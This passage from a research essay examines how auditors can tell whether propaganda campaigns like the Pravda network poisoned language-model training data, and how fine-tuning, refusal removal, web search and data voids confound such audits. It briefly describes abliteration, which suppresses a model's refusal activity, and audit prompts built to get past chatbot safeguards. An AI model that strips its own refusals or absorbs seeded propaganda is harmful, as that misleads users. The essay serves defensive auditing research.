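A larger model with more training data recalls more of what it trained on, including claims that were on the web before the campaign. If the seeded narratives were more common in that earlier text than the comparison narratives were, the estimate of the campaign's effect will be too high. Testing models of several sizes from one generation shows how strongly size affects the answers, although the amount of training data often changes with size. For example, Google trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 4 trillion tokens and the 27-billion-parameter version on 14 trillion.

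More multilingual training text can raise or lower the estimate, because Russian text, for instance, includes both state media and their critics. Researchers should therefore ask about the campaign's narratives and the comparison narratives in the same language, and choose comparison narratives that circulated in that language.

A stricter quality filter tends to lower the estimate of the campaign's effect. It may remove the campaign's own pages, in which case the campaign did have less effect on this model. But it may also remove older pages with the same claims, which the before model trained on. The after model could then repeat the claims less often than the before model even if some campaign text got through. A researcher can check for this by also testing false claims from equally poor websites unrelated to the campaign. If the filter is responsible, the after model should repeat those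 less often too.

Developers also train models on synthetic text, meaning text written by other models. *MamayLM v1.0*, from INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute that adapts Gemma for Ukrainian, describes how a larger model generated questions and answers about Ukrainian history and culture. If the larger model had trained on a campaign's text, it could pass the campaign's claims on to a model whose own web data ends before the campaign. The before model would then already show part of the effect, and the estimate would be too low. The estimate would also be too low if the larger model wrote careful corrections that only the after model trained on. If the developer names the larger model, researchers can guard against the first problem by treating the later of the two models' cutoffs, the larger model's and the before model's, as the before model's cutoff.

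Version numbers don't indicate how large these changes are. Between versions 0.1 and 1.0 of MamayLM, INSAIT moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, switched to a different collection of Ukrainian web text and changed how it merged separately trained models.

### Models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian users

*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) measured how much adapting a model can change its answers about the war in Ukraine. It tested Gemma 3 12B and three models that other developers had made from it. A mostly Ukrainian university team made Lapa and INSAIT made MamayLM, both for Ukrainian, and an independent developer made Saiga for Russian.

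The test covered ten Russian narratives. For each question, the model had to divide 100% between a factual position and a Russian one. One question, for example, set the position that Ukrainians are a distinct nation against the thesis that they and the Russians are "one people". Kamińska and Klynina asked every question in English, Ukrainian and Russian and in two formats, which gave 240 results. In the "expert" format, they told the model to act as a neutral historian and rank the arguments on each side before giving a percentage. In the conversational format, they asked for only about three sentences per side. They left the system prompt, which normally holds a developer's standing instructions, empty. The models always chose the most probable next token, and all five repetitions of a question gave the same percentage.

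| Model | Average support for the factual position, Russian expert questions |
|---|---|
| Lapa | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70% |
| MamayLM | 77.5% |
| Saiga | 78% |

Lapa, the model for Ukrainian users, was thus the least resistant to Russian disinformation, and Saiga, the model for Russian users, was the most resistant. Lapa's answers favoured the Russian position on six of the ten narratives. The two models differed most on the claim that a "Nazi regime" governs Ukraine, where the factual position received 30% from Lapa and 95% from Saiga. Both models listed similar facts, such as the poor election results of Ukraine's far-right parties, but Saiga's answers labelled the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa's presented them as legitimate historical counterarguments.

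If a researcher mistook Gemma for a before model and Lapa for an after model, support for the facts would appear to have fallen by 19.5 percentage points. With Saiga as the after model, it would appear to have risen by eight. Comparison narratives would not reliably correct this. On Russia's annexation of Crimea, all four models gave the factual position 75%. With Saiga as the before model, Lapa as the after model, the "Nazi regime" as the seeded narrative and Crimea as the comparison, the calculation is:

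(30 − 95) − (75 − 75) = −65 points

These are the most extreme narratives in the study, so a real audit would rarely have an error this large. But adaptation can move two claims about the same war by very different amounts, which violates the parallel-trends assumption.

Kamińska and Klynina attribute the differences to fine-tuning, since all the models share Gemma 3's architecture. However, the three adapted models did not start from the same version or go through the same kind of training. Lapa's developers replaced 80,000 of Gemma's roughly 250,000 vocabulary tokens with Ukrainian ones before further pretraining and post-training, according to lapa-llm's model card, *lapa v0.1.3 instruct*. INSAIT trained its model on 81 billion tokens of Ukrainian and English text. Saiga's developer started from a Gemma assistant whose refusals someone had already removed, according to *IlyaGusev/saiga_gemma3_12b*,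 a hosting company's description of the model. According to that assistant's Hugging Face page, *Gemma 3 12B IT Abliterated*, its developer compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, identified the pattern associated with refusing, and suppressed it in most layers. Removing the refusals may also have made Saiga's verdicts more emphatic, but the study did not test this.

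The results therefore cannot show which step changed the answers. Lapa's team told the Ukrainian news site dev.ua that it added 35 billion tokens, about 0.3% of what Google used for Gemma 3 12B. A little text late in training may be enough to change political answers, but the new vocabulary and post-training could also be responsible. The study also cannot rule out that Lapa's additional text contained Russian propaganda. The team scored its data for propaganda and claims in its model card that tests confirmed the filtering worked, but it gives no figures. Kamińska and Klynina attribute the results to Lapa training mostly on literary and everyday text, while Saiga's data included rebuttals of Russian claims. This is conjecture, because they did not analyse either model's training data.

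Their comparison between languages is also weaker than it looks. They report each model's distance from the average of all four, so one model's low scores raise the others' results. Over the ten expert questions, Saiga's total distance above the average grew from 55 points in English to 90 in Russian, which they interpret as stronger rejection of disinformation in Russian. But Lapa's total fell from 95 points below the average to 185 below it. That drop alone would raise each of the other models by 30 points, so Saiga's own scores may have barely changed.

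Two other results are reasons to be cautious about single percentages. In the Russian expert format, Gemma answered that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was much stronger but gave that position only 35%, compared with 75% in the conversational format. Two of the models also answered the Crimea question in identical words, which is surprising after such different training and might be due to an error in running or recording the test.

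A researcher can measure the effect of post-training with a placebo test, which compares two versions that have the same pretraining. Lapa 0.1.2 and 0.1.3 are such a pair, because lapa-llm lists only "alignment fixes" and a pipeline test as changes between them. If answers about seeded narratives move by ten points between such versions, post-training alone could explain a five-point rise between a before model and an after model.

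### Refusals and system prompts

A newer assistant may repeat a claim less often only because it refuses more questions about the subject, and a refusal reveals little about what it would otherwise have answered. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four models from different companies, separates bias in the training data from the effect of guardrails, the rules that restrict an assistant's answers. The model from the Chinese company DeepSeek blocked false claims that attacked Xi Jinping or Emmanuel Macron. When the auditors asked it to rate Xi, its reasoning text routinely mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan, but its final answers did not bring them up.

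A change in how often a model refuses to answer can obscure the campaign's effect. Suppose the before and after models each repeat a claim in 20 of 200 responses, but the before model refuses 20 times and the after model refuses 100 times. Across all responses, the repetition rate is 10% for both models, which suggests the campaign had no effect. Among the questions the models answered, the rate rises from 11% to 20%. This second comparison can also mislead, because a model may refuse precisely the questions on which it would have rejected the claim. It is safest to report refusals separately and give a range for the repetition rate. The after model's range would be 10% to 60%, where the upper end assumes it would have repeated the claim every time it refused.

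Refusal rules may also affect seeded and comparison narratives differently. In the same audit, OpenAI's model agreed much less often with false claims that attacked a leader than with false claims that praised one. A study of stories that attack Volodymyr Zelensky should therefore use comparison narratives that attack other politicians.

System prompts can raise or lower the estimate, and a developer can change one without retraining the model. Gemma's 40-point shift on the "one people" question shows how much instructions about the form of an answer can matter. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the developer's programming interface (API) and giving both models the same system prompt.

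### Old claims that surface without new exposure

Better post-training can also bring out something that both versions learned long ago. Many developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model tries several answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) applied this method to three assistants, using 1,052 harmless factual questions, none of which involved email addresses.

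Before and after this training, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 people from the Enron corpus, a public collection of messages from a collapsed American energy company. They had excluded addresses that followed an obvious pattern, such as first name and surname. They also asked the models to list any Enron addresses they knew.

| Model | Of 200 requested addresses, recalled before | Recalled after | Real addresses listed freely before | Listed after |
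|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 27 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 | 50 | 83 |

Guessing does not explain the increase, because the models never produced the addresses that the researchers had made up for 100 fictional employees. A drop in refusals does not explain it either, because DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.78% of requests both before and after. Zhang and Mireshghallah chose the checkpoint with the highest recall, which somewhat overstates the gains, but that choice can hardly account for a rise from 31 to 74.

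Similarly, a newer assistant might repeat a claim from old Russian state media that its predecessor had also memorised but rarely mentioned. This would make the estimate too high if the models had memorised the seeded narratives better than the comparison narratives. It is uncertain how far this applies to propaganda, because a false story can take many forms, whereas an email address is a fixed string. Training that rewards correct answers might also teach a model to reject false stories.

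A researcher should look for the claim in the before model with more than ordinary questions, for example by having the model complete older articles about the subject or by measuring the probability it assigns to the false answer. If the claim is already in the before model, the newer assistant could repeat it without any new exposure.

### Changes under an unchanged name

A model can also change while researchers are testing it. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions, asked each in 22 variations, and added 32 unrelated ones from standard tests. Some questions, such as who would win a certain state, had answers that might change with events, while others, such as how the election process works,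 should have had stable answers.

They converted each answer into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and measured how far it was from the same model's average answer to that question. This method detects whether answers change, but not whether they become more or less accurate.

Without web search, a model's answers should change persistently only when its developer updates something. Yet Cen and colleagues saw the answers of several such models jump on three dates. On 2 October, OpenAI switched the name "gpt-4o" from the May 2024 version to the August version, which explains a jump in that model alone. They found no clear cause for the jumps on 3 and 24 September. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers shifted on both dates, even though they had requested a specific dated version.

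The jump on 3 September might have come from the study itself. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI changed that day, as did the version of Perplexity's model in the study, so a change in the researchers' software is at least as plausible as simultaneous updates by two companies. The researchers suspect a similar problem in a later jump, when more answers from GPT-4o with web search were cut off at the study's limit of 128 tokens.

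Most changes in content were small. After 24 September, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused to predict the vote by income but added that poorer voters may lean Democratic. However, the model's answers changed around that date on questions related to current events and not on the stable ones, although it had no access to the news. A researcher using difference-in-differences with the stable questions as the comparison group would have wrongly attributed the change to events in the election.

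Unexplained shifts like these can push an estimate either way. It helps to request dated versions, ask both models the same questions on the same days through the same software, and repeat some unrelated questions throughout. Cen and colleagues also note that chatbots often behave differently from the same models accessed through an API. An API gives researchers more control, but the results may not match what ordinary users see.

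### Changes in the rest of the training data

Between two cutoffs, the web also gains much text that the campaign did not publish. If a real event resembles one of the campaign's claims, ordinary reporting about it can make the after model more likely to repeat the claim, which makes the estimate of the campaign's effect too high. Reporting that contradicts the claim can make the estimate too low.

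Kamińska and Klynina suggest that their four models agreed about Crimea because its legal status is extensively documented. They give a similar reason for the result on the killings of civilians in Bucha, where even Lapa never gave the factual position less than 60%. If courts and investigators keep publishing evidence about Bucha, a later model may reject denials more firmly even while a campaign spreads them. Researchers can check for this by measuring how much outside coverage each claim received between the two cutoffs. The comparison narratives should have had similar growth in coverage.

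Fact-checks usually restate a claim before rejecting it, so a model trained on them may be better able to reproduce the claim but also more likely to reject it. Fact-checks lower the estimate of the campaign's effect if researchers count only answers that present the claim as true, but can raise it if they count every mention. Researchers therefore need separate categories for answers that endorse the claim, reject it, or mention it without judgement.

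Published audits of a campaign can make it look less effective than it was. NewsGuard's 2025 audit of the Pravda network publicised several of the network's false claims, and other outlets reported on them. A later model may have learned from this coverage that the claims are false, or its developer may have used them in post-training. Auditors are especially likely to reuse these well-known claims. They could detect the problem by also testing claims that the network spread about as often but that no audit mentioned. If the later model repeats only the publicised claims less often than the earlier model did, the audits are a likely reason.

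### Why Pravda is hard to separate from its sources

The state media and Telegram channels that the Pravda network copies are the hardest outside influence to remove. Kamińska and Klynina trace the "one people" thesis from imperial Russia to an essay Vladimir Putin published in July 2021, almost two years before the first "pravda" site. State media had also spread such narratives for years.

These sources also kept publishing after the network started. When they promote a claim more heavily, the network has more articles to copy, so the amounts of text from both tend to rise together. Researchers cannot use ordinary comparison narratives to separate the network's effect from that of its sources, because neither promoted those narratives.

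Suppose a model's rate of repeating a claim rises by one percentage point for every 1,000 pages containing that claim in its training data. Between two cutoffs, the data gains 2,000 such pages from state media and 3,000 from the Pravda network. The rate then rises by five points, three of them due to the network. A researcher who sees only the model's answers might attribute all five to the network.

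Even an exact count of Pravda pages may not measure the network's contribution. If a developer removes duplicates, it might keep Pravda's copy of an RT article and delete the original. That copy makes no difference, because without the network the model would have trained on the same text from RT. If the developer excludes RT's website but not Pravda's, the copy may be the only one left, in which case the article's whole effect is due to the network.

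Researchers could test the models in languages in which the network publishes and its sources do not. If Welsh turned out to be such a language, a rise in false answers in Welsh beyond the rise in Russian would point towards the network. But a model can apply what it learned from Russian text when it answers in Welsh, which would make the network's contribution harder to detect. Researchers could also use comparison narratives that the same state media promoted but the network did not copy. This would remove much of the sources' influence, although a network that copies millions of articles may leave few suitable claims.

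### When post-training hides a real effect

If a new assistant repeats a campaign's claims no more often than the old one, post-training may be hiding what the model learned, as instruction tuning did in the experiment by Graf and colleagues. The Enron results also show that a model's weights can contain far more information than its ordinary output shows. After the additional training, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced at least 43 addresses that it had not produced before. Zhang and Mireshghallah had not included any of them in that training, so they must already have been in the weights.

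A null result in an assistant is good news for its current users, but it does not show that the base model is unaffected. Developers can change post-training without repeating pretraining, so a claim that one version suppresses could reappear in the next. Other people can also apply different post-training to an open base model, or remove an assistant's refusals. Saiga, for example, was made from a version whose refusals had been removed.

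Where developers have released the base models, testing them is the most direct check. A researcher can compare the probabilities that each base model gives to a true and a false version of the same sentence, then repeat the test on the assistants. If the false version has become more probable in the newer base model but not in its assistant, post-training is probably hiding the change. With closed chatbots, researchers can only vary the questions and their format, so a null result is much weaker evidence about the underlying weights.

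## How does web search distort before-and-after audits?

If a developer adds web search to a chatbot between two audits, or changes how the chatbot uses it, the answers can shift as much as they would if a campaign had poisoned the training data. The best-known audits of how chatbots respond to real propaganda tested products that could search the web, so they are weak evidence about what the models had learned from training data.

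### NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda network

For its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and put each to ten chatbots in three ways. The "innocent" version was a neutral question about the claim, and the "leading" version was a question that assumed the claim was true. The "malign" version was a prompt designed to elicit disinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither, for example when the chatbot said it lacked context. Answers that repeated a claim but urged caution counted as repetitions.

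In 56 of the 450 answers, the chatbot linked to Pravda articles that contained false claims, which is good evidence that it searched the web. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least about 95 of them had no such link. But those answers did not necessarily come from training. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, and the others may have found the claim on a site outside the network. The malign prompts could also have produced false answers without any influence from the network.

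The audit had no baseline either. In mid-2024, NewsGuard had tested chatbots from the ten largest AI companies on a different set of 19 Russian narratives, and the chatbots repeated them 31.75% of the time, according to a report on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The two rates are almost equal, but because the tests used different claims, this does not show that the network had no effect in the meantime.

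### The rise from 18% to 35%

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) looks more like a before-and-after test. Ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard links both changes to web search. Chatbots that used to cite their training cutoff or decline a sensitive question now look for an answer online, where they may treat unreliable sites as credible.

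Search could have produced the whole rise in false answers without any change in training data. Out of every 100 questions in 2024, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 18, debunked it in 51 and did not answer 31. Suppose the developers then added search and changed nothing else, the 69 answers stayed the same, and the chatbots answered the other 31 questions, 17 falsely and 14 correctly. That would give 35 false answers and 65 debunks, the same as in 2025. Of the new answers, 55% would be false, about twice the rate among the questions the chatbots had already answered (18 of 69, or 26%). That is plausible if the chatbots had mostly declined questions about very recent events, on which there was little reliable reporting, but this cannot be confirmed from the published totals.

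The size and even the direction of the change depend on how one counts non-responses. Among answered questions, the false rate rose from 26% to 35%, about half the increase in the headline figures. NewsGuard's (2025) press release also gives a fail rate that combines non-responses with false answers, and this fell from 49% to 35%. The chatbots therefore both repeated and debunked more false claims in 2025. If they had answered every question in 2024, their false rate that year could have been anywhere from 18% to 49%, a range that includes the 2025 rate of 35%.

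NewsGuard also chooses new claims for each edition, which makes the comparison harder to interpret:

| Audit | Chatbots | Repeated claim | Non-response | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | 11 | Over 28% | Not stated | Not stated |

The July figures come from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and the latest from its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard repeated the audit in May 2026, but its public summary gives no rate.

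Between July and August 2025, the rate of false answers rose by 15 percentage points, almost as much as over the whole year. The July audit included one more chatbot, but this can't explain the rise, because even if that chatbot had repeated no false claims, the other ten would have averaged only 22%. Some products also received new models, but ten chatbots are unlikely to have deteriorated this much in a month. The August claims were probably harder. Each audit uses ten claims (Euronews, 2025), so a few difficult ones can raise the overall rate substantially.

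The claims in the June 2025 audit were also too new for the chatbots to have learned in pretraining, because they had spread online during that same month (NewsGuard, 2025). Older propaganda might have made the chatbots more likely to repeat a new false story, but the audit cannot separate that effect from the effect of search.

Adding search does not explain every chatbot's result. Perplexity had been searching the web since at least 2023, yet The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated 14 of 30 (46.67%) a year later. The change could be due to harder claims, poorer search results, a new underlying model or a change in how Perplexity weighed its sources.

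### Asking the same questions twice

Asking the same questions in both rounds avoids the problem of changing claims. Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as information warriors?*, put 28 questions about Russian narratives on the war in Ukraine to three chatbots connected to search engines. They asked them in English, Russian and Ukrainian in October 2023 and again in May 2024. The table gives the share of answers that matched the researchers' factual baseline:

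| Chatbot | English | Russian | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, later Gemini | 64% → 75% | 56% → 25% | 96% → 61% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 46% → 64% | 46% → 57% | 64% → 54% |
| Perplexity | 61% → 96% | 4% → 82% | 64% → 89% |

Perplexity's free version used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in both rounds, yet its accuracy in English rose by 35 points. Better search results or new instructions from Perplexity could explain this rise without any new pretraining. Its accuracy rose even more in Russian, mostly because it had fewer non-responses than in 2023, when it failed to answer 86% of the Russian questions properly.

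Google replaced its underlying model between the rounds, and accuracy in Ukrainian fell from 96% to 61%. Some of the drop was due to non-responses, because Bard had answered every Ukrainian question while Gemini gave no relevant answer to 21%. About 77% of Gemini's relevant answers were accurate. The drop alone does not show that Gemini had trained on propaganda, because the new model, its new refusal rules and different search results all arrived together.

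Chance can also affect the scores in such a small test. The researchers asked each question once per language and round, so a single answer changes a score by 3.6 points. In another study, some of the same researchers found that up to 53% of a chatbot's responses could differ between repetitions.

Reusing questions can also distort the comparison, because companies can correct individual answers after an audit. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which the US broadcaster and NewsGuard put 30 questions about 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. NPR also tested the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. After NPR told Microsoft which questions had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, and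 Google said it had updated some of its responses. Auditors who reused the same questions would therefore find an improvement, but it would be weak evidence of better answers to other questions or of changes to the models' weights. Auditors can guard against this by keeping some questions private.

### Data voids

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less disinformation than NewsGuard had. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 through their ordinary web interfaces. They ran four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and about two-thirds of those came from Gemini. Links to the Pravda network appeared in 34 of the 416 answers (8%), but only four answers used such a link to support disinformation.

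The two audits' results, 5% and 33%, are less contradictory than they look. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, and these differ greatly. In its August 2025 audit, for example, Claude repeated 10% of the claims and Inflection's chatbot 56.67%. A third of NewsGuard's prompts in the Pravda audit were designed to elicit disinformation, and it counted cautious repetitions as false answers. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for relying on obscure prompts and not publishing all of them. They also accuse it of confusing repeated claims with claims that the chatbot had flagged as disinformation. That last accusation is only partly fair, because NewsGuard counted debunks separately, although it did group cautious repetitions with confident ones.

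They attribute the Pravda links to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources cover so little that a search mostly returns poor sources. Five of their questions came from NewsGuard, five copied very specific claims from Pravda articles, such as details about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, and three concerned well-known claims that reputable media had debunked. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's questions, 20 were responses to the specific claims, and none were responses to the well-known claims.

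A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited by NPR, also found that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are rare. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, sampled documented propaganda and news items automatically instead of picking a few claims by hand. The five models they tested produced propaganda much less often than earlier small audits would suggest, especially in response to questions that resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine. An audit that mainly tests obscure claims will therefore overstate how often ordinary users encounter propaganda.

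But the results cannot rule out an effect through training. Alyukov and colleagues reason that if the network had manipulated the models, Pravda links would have appeared across many kinds of questions. But links show what a chatbot found by searching, and a model could learn a claim in training without citing the network. It would also learn the claim most easily on the same obscure subjects, where there is little other text to learn from. Search and training would therefore both produce more errors in data voids, and only a test without search could separate their effects. Such a test would probably have found little in April 2025, because so few English Pravda articles had reached Common Crawl by late 2024.

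Propagandists can also exploit data voids deliberately, by choosing subjects that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues think this is unlikely for the Pravda network, which copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. But mass copying can still fill a void unintentionally.

Data voids can distort a before-and-after audit because a chatbot with search may change its answers when the web changes, even if its weights stay the same. Suppose a false story appears on Monday and the first fact-check on Friday. The chatbot may repeat the story on Tuesday and debunk it the following week. If researchers test the old model on Tuesday and the new one a week later, the new model will look more resistant to propaganda. They can avoid this by testing both models on the same day.

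### What a comparison of four models can show

Alyukov and colleagues' *Model comparison appendix for “LLMs grooming or data voids?”* (2025) compares pairs of models from the same company, using only the chatbots in the United Kingdom:

| Model | Questions × repetitions | Answers supporting disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 13 × 4 | 6% |
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 13 × 4 | 0% |
| Grok-2 | 7 × 4 | 0% |
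| Grok-3 | 7 × 4 | 10% |

The percentages correspond to about three false answers from ChatGPT-4o and three from Grok-3. If both models in a pair were equally likely to give a false answer, all three would come from the same model about a quarter of the time. This estimate assumes that the answers are independent. In the main study, however, repeated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok-2 differed in only 3–4% of cases, so all three false answers could easily concern a single claim.

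The zeros are also uncertain. A model that gave false answers 10% of the time would produce none in 28 independent answers about one time in twenty. Grok-2's true rate might therefore be close to the rate observed for Grok-3.

Even a large difference between the models would not have shown what caused it. ChatGPT-4o-mini is a smaller model of the same generation as ChatGPT-4o, so comparing them mainly tests the effect of size. Grok-3 succeeded Grok-2, but it could have searched more often, retrieved different pages or had different post-training. The appendix supports its authors' conclusion that results for one model may not apply to another from the same company, but it can't show whether either company's newer training data contained more propaganda.

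### The timing of an invented disease

Dates can sometimes rule out training as the source of an answer. The clearest example is bixonimania, a fake eye disease invented by researchers at the University of Gothenburg. They first described it online on 15 March 2024 and also published fake papers about it. By April, according to Smithsonian Magazine, Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

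The chatbots gave these answers at most six and a half weeks after the first publication. That is too soon for the text to have reached them through pretraining, so they must have picked up the disease some other way, most likely through search.

The other possibility is that the chatbots made up their answers. A model asked about a disease with a plausible name may invent symptoms without having read anything about it. This could explain an answer such as ChatGPT's if the user had already named the disease. But some chatbots mentioned bixonimania when asked about discoloured eyelids. A model could hardly invent the same made-up name from a description of symptoms, so these answers are much stronger evidence of search.

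Correct answers can also come from search rather than training. In June 2026, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When NPR and NewsGuard asked in mid-July why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected the premise. They could not have learned about the attack in pretraining, so search probably helped them resist the propaganda.

If a model repeats a false claim within weeks of its publication, the timing suggests that the model found it through web search. The same answer two years later could come from either search or training. The April 2024 answers therefore do not show whether later models learned about bixonimania from their training data.

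To test whether a model learned about the bixonimania hoax in training, researchers could turn search off and compare a model whose training data ends before 15 March 2024, such as Llama 3.1, with later ones. They should describe the symptoms before naming the disease, and also ask about invented diseases that nobody has published. If a later model discusses all the invented diseases with equal confidence, it is probably just accepting the names it is given. If it produces the name bixonimania from the symptoms alone, it was very probably trained on text about the hoax.

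Publicity has made this test unreliable for the newest models. News coverage of the experiment spread in April 2026, and the OECD's register of AI incidents has an entry dated 9 April, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). The disease now has its own Wikipedia page. A model trained on this coverage may have learned about the disease only from reports that debunk it, so its answers would no longer show the effect of the original fake papers.

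The "after" model's training data should therefore end between mid-2024 and March 2026. Claude Fable 5's stated cutoff falls within that window. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured knowledge extends past March 2026, as do the stated cutoffs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

### Testing the same weights with and without search

The most direct way to separate search from training is to test each model twice, once with search on and once with it off. The weights stay the same, so any difference between the two tests comes from search and the instructions that go with it. The following rates of repetition are invented:

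| | Search off | Search on | Added by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before model | 8% | 20% | 12 points |
| After model | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

If the before model originally had no search and the after model has it by default, researchers comparing the two products would find a rise from 8% to 30%. With search off in both, the rise is two points. They would still have to check that smaller rise against the change on comparison narratives, since new post-training could also have caused it.

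Search raises the after model's rate by eight points more than it raises the before model's. The after model may search more often, read more pages or rely on them more heavily. Training on the campaign's text may also have made it more likely to repeat false claims from the pages it finds. In that case, a test without search would miss part of the training effect. But the extra eight points alone are not evidence of poisoning, because a developer can change how a model uses search for many reasons unrelated to the campaign.

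Without search, the questions must concern subjects covered in the training data of the model trained before the campaign. A benchmark by the Estonian Language Institute, described in *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda*, could supply suitable questions. It has neutral, biased and malicious questions on each of 14 broad themes, including Crimea and the annexation of the Baltic states during the Second World War.

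### Why consumer products are hard to test

A consumer chatbot may not let users turn search off, or may decide for itself when to search. It may search even when told not to, and an answer without links may still rely on web pages. Researchers can check by asking about an event from the previous day. A correct, detailed answer shows that the chatbot still has access to recent information, but a failure to answer does not prove that it has none.

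Researchers can usually leave out the search tool when they use an API, but companies can then object that the results do not apply to their products. Companies raised this objection after a study by the British think tank Demos, described in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). Demos tested five companies' models on 50 narratives from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. In 16.6% of answers, the models endorsed the organisation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate.

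OpenAI replied that the model in the study had been available only through its API, not in ChatGPT, and had since been retired. Mistral drew a similar distinction between its raw models and its finished assistant. These objections matter when studying what ordinary users see, but less when studying what a model learned in training, because the raw model is a better test of that. To answer both questions, researchers need to test the API without search and the consumer product with its default settings.

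The retirement of old models is a more serious obstacle, because a before-and-after test needs the old model. The 2024 versions in NewsGuard's yearly comparison ran with the search tools and web of that time, and nobody can recreate those conditions from the published percentages. If a developer has withdrawn the old model, researchers can't rerun it with search turned off. They can save a model's answers before it is withdrawn, but only to questions they have already thought of.

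## What do open models with documented data add?

Auditors of a commercial chatbot have to infer from dates and completion tests whether it trained on a campaign's text. With a fully open model, they can search the training data, which the developer publishes along with the code, checkpoints and weights. Llama, Gemma and Qwen aren't fully open, because their developers release the weights but not the data, so DFRLab could only test Llama by giving it the openings of articles.

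Researchers can search open training data to find out whether a model trained on a text and, if the developer also published the order of the data, at what point in training. The search cannot show how the model would have answered without that text, but researchers can remove the text from the data, or add it, and train a second model to compare with the first.

### Finding a campaign's text

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, indexed the training corpora of three open models to make them fully searchable. The largest index covers about six trillion tokens of Dolma 3, the pretraining data of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models. It takes up 52 terabytes and required 60,000–70,000 hours of processor time. Given a passage, the researchers' software finds the stretches that appear word for word in the corpus and retrieves the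 documents that contain them. A match proves that the text is in the corpus, whereas a completion test can only show that it probably is.

A match does not always identify the source. Of 2,000 everyday English sentences that volunteers wrote for a public collection, 826 also appeared in Dolma 3. A researcher looking for Pravda articles would therefore need to search for long passages or the pages' web addresses. Exact matching also misses reworded copies.

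*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) used a looser method to look for Chinese state media in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl. It compared these documents with 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. Two human checkers reviewed a sample of pairs just above the threshold and judged that at least 86% and 95% respectively involved copying.

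About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched state text. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Most matching documents contained only sections of state text, and just 12% came from a known government or news site. The matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one, but this compares state text copied anywhere with pages on a single domain. When the researchers also searched for copied Wikipedia text, the ratio was 12 to one.

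Even if researchers confirm that a model was trained on an article, they learn little about its ordinary answers. When Barmina and colleagues gave models the opening of a training document, the longest stretch of training text in the output averaged 25–32 tokens, compared with 13–18 when they gave the models ordinary sentences. A model may be able to recite an article that it rarely repeats in normal use.

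### Successive OLMo models as a before-and-after pair

The Allen Institute has released three generations of open models, presented in *OLMo* (2024), *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The first was trained on the corpus described in *Dolma* (2024), which contains three trillion tokens of English text.

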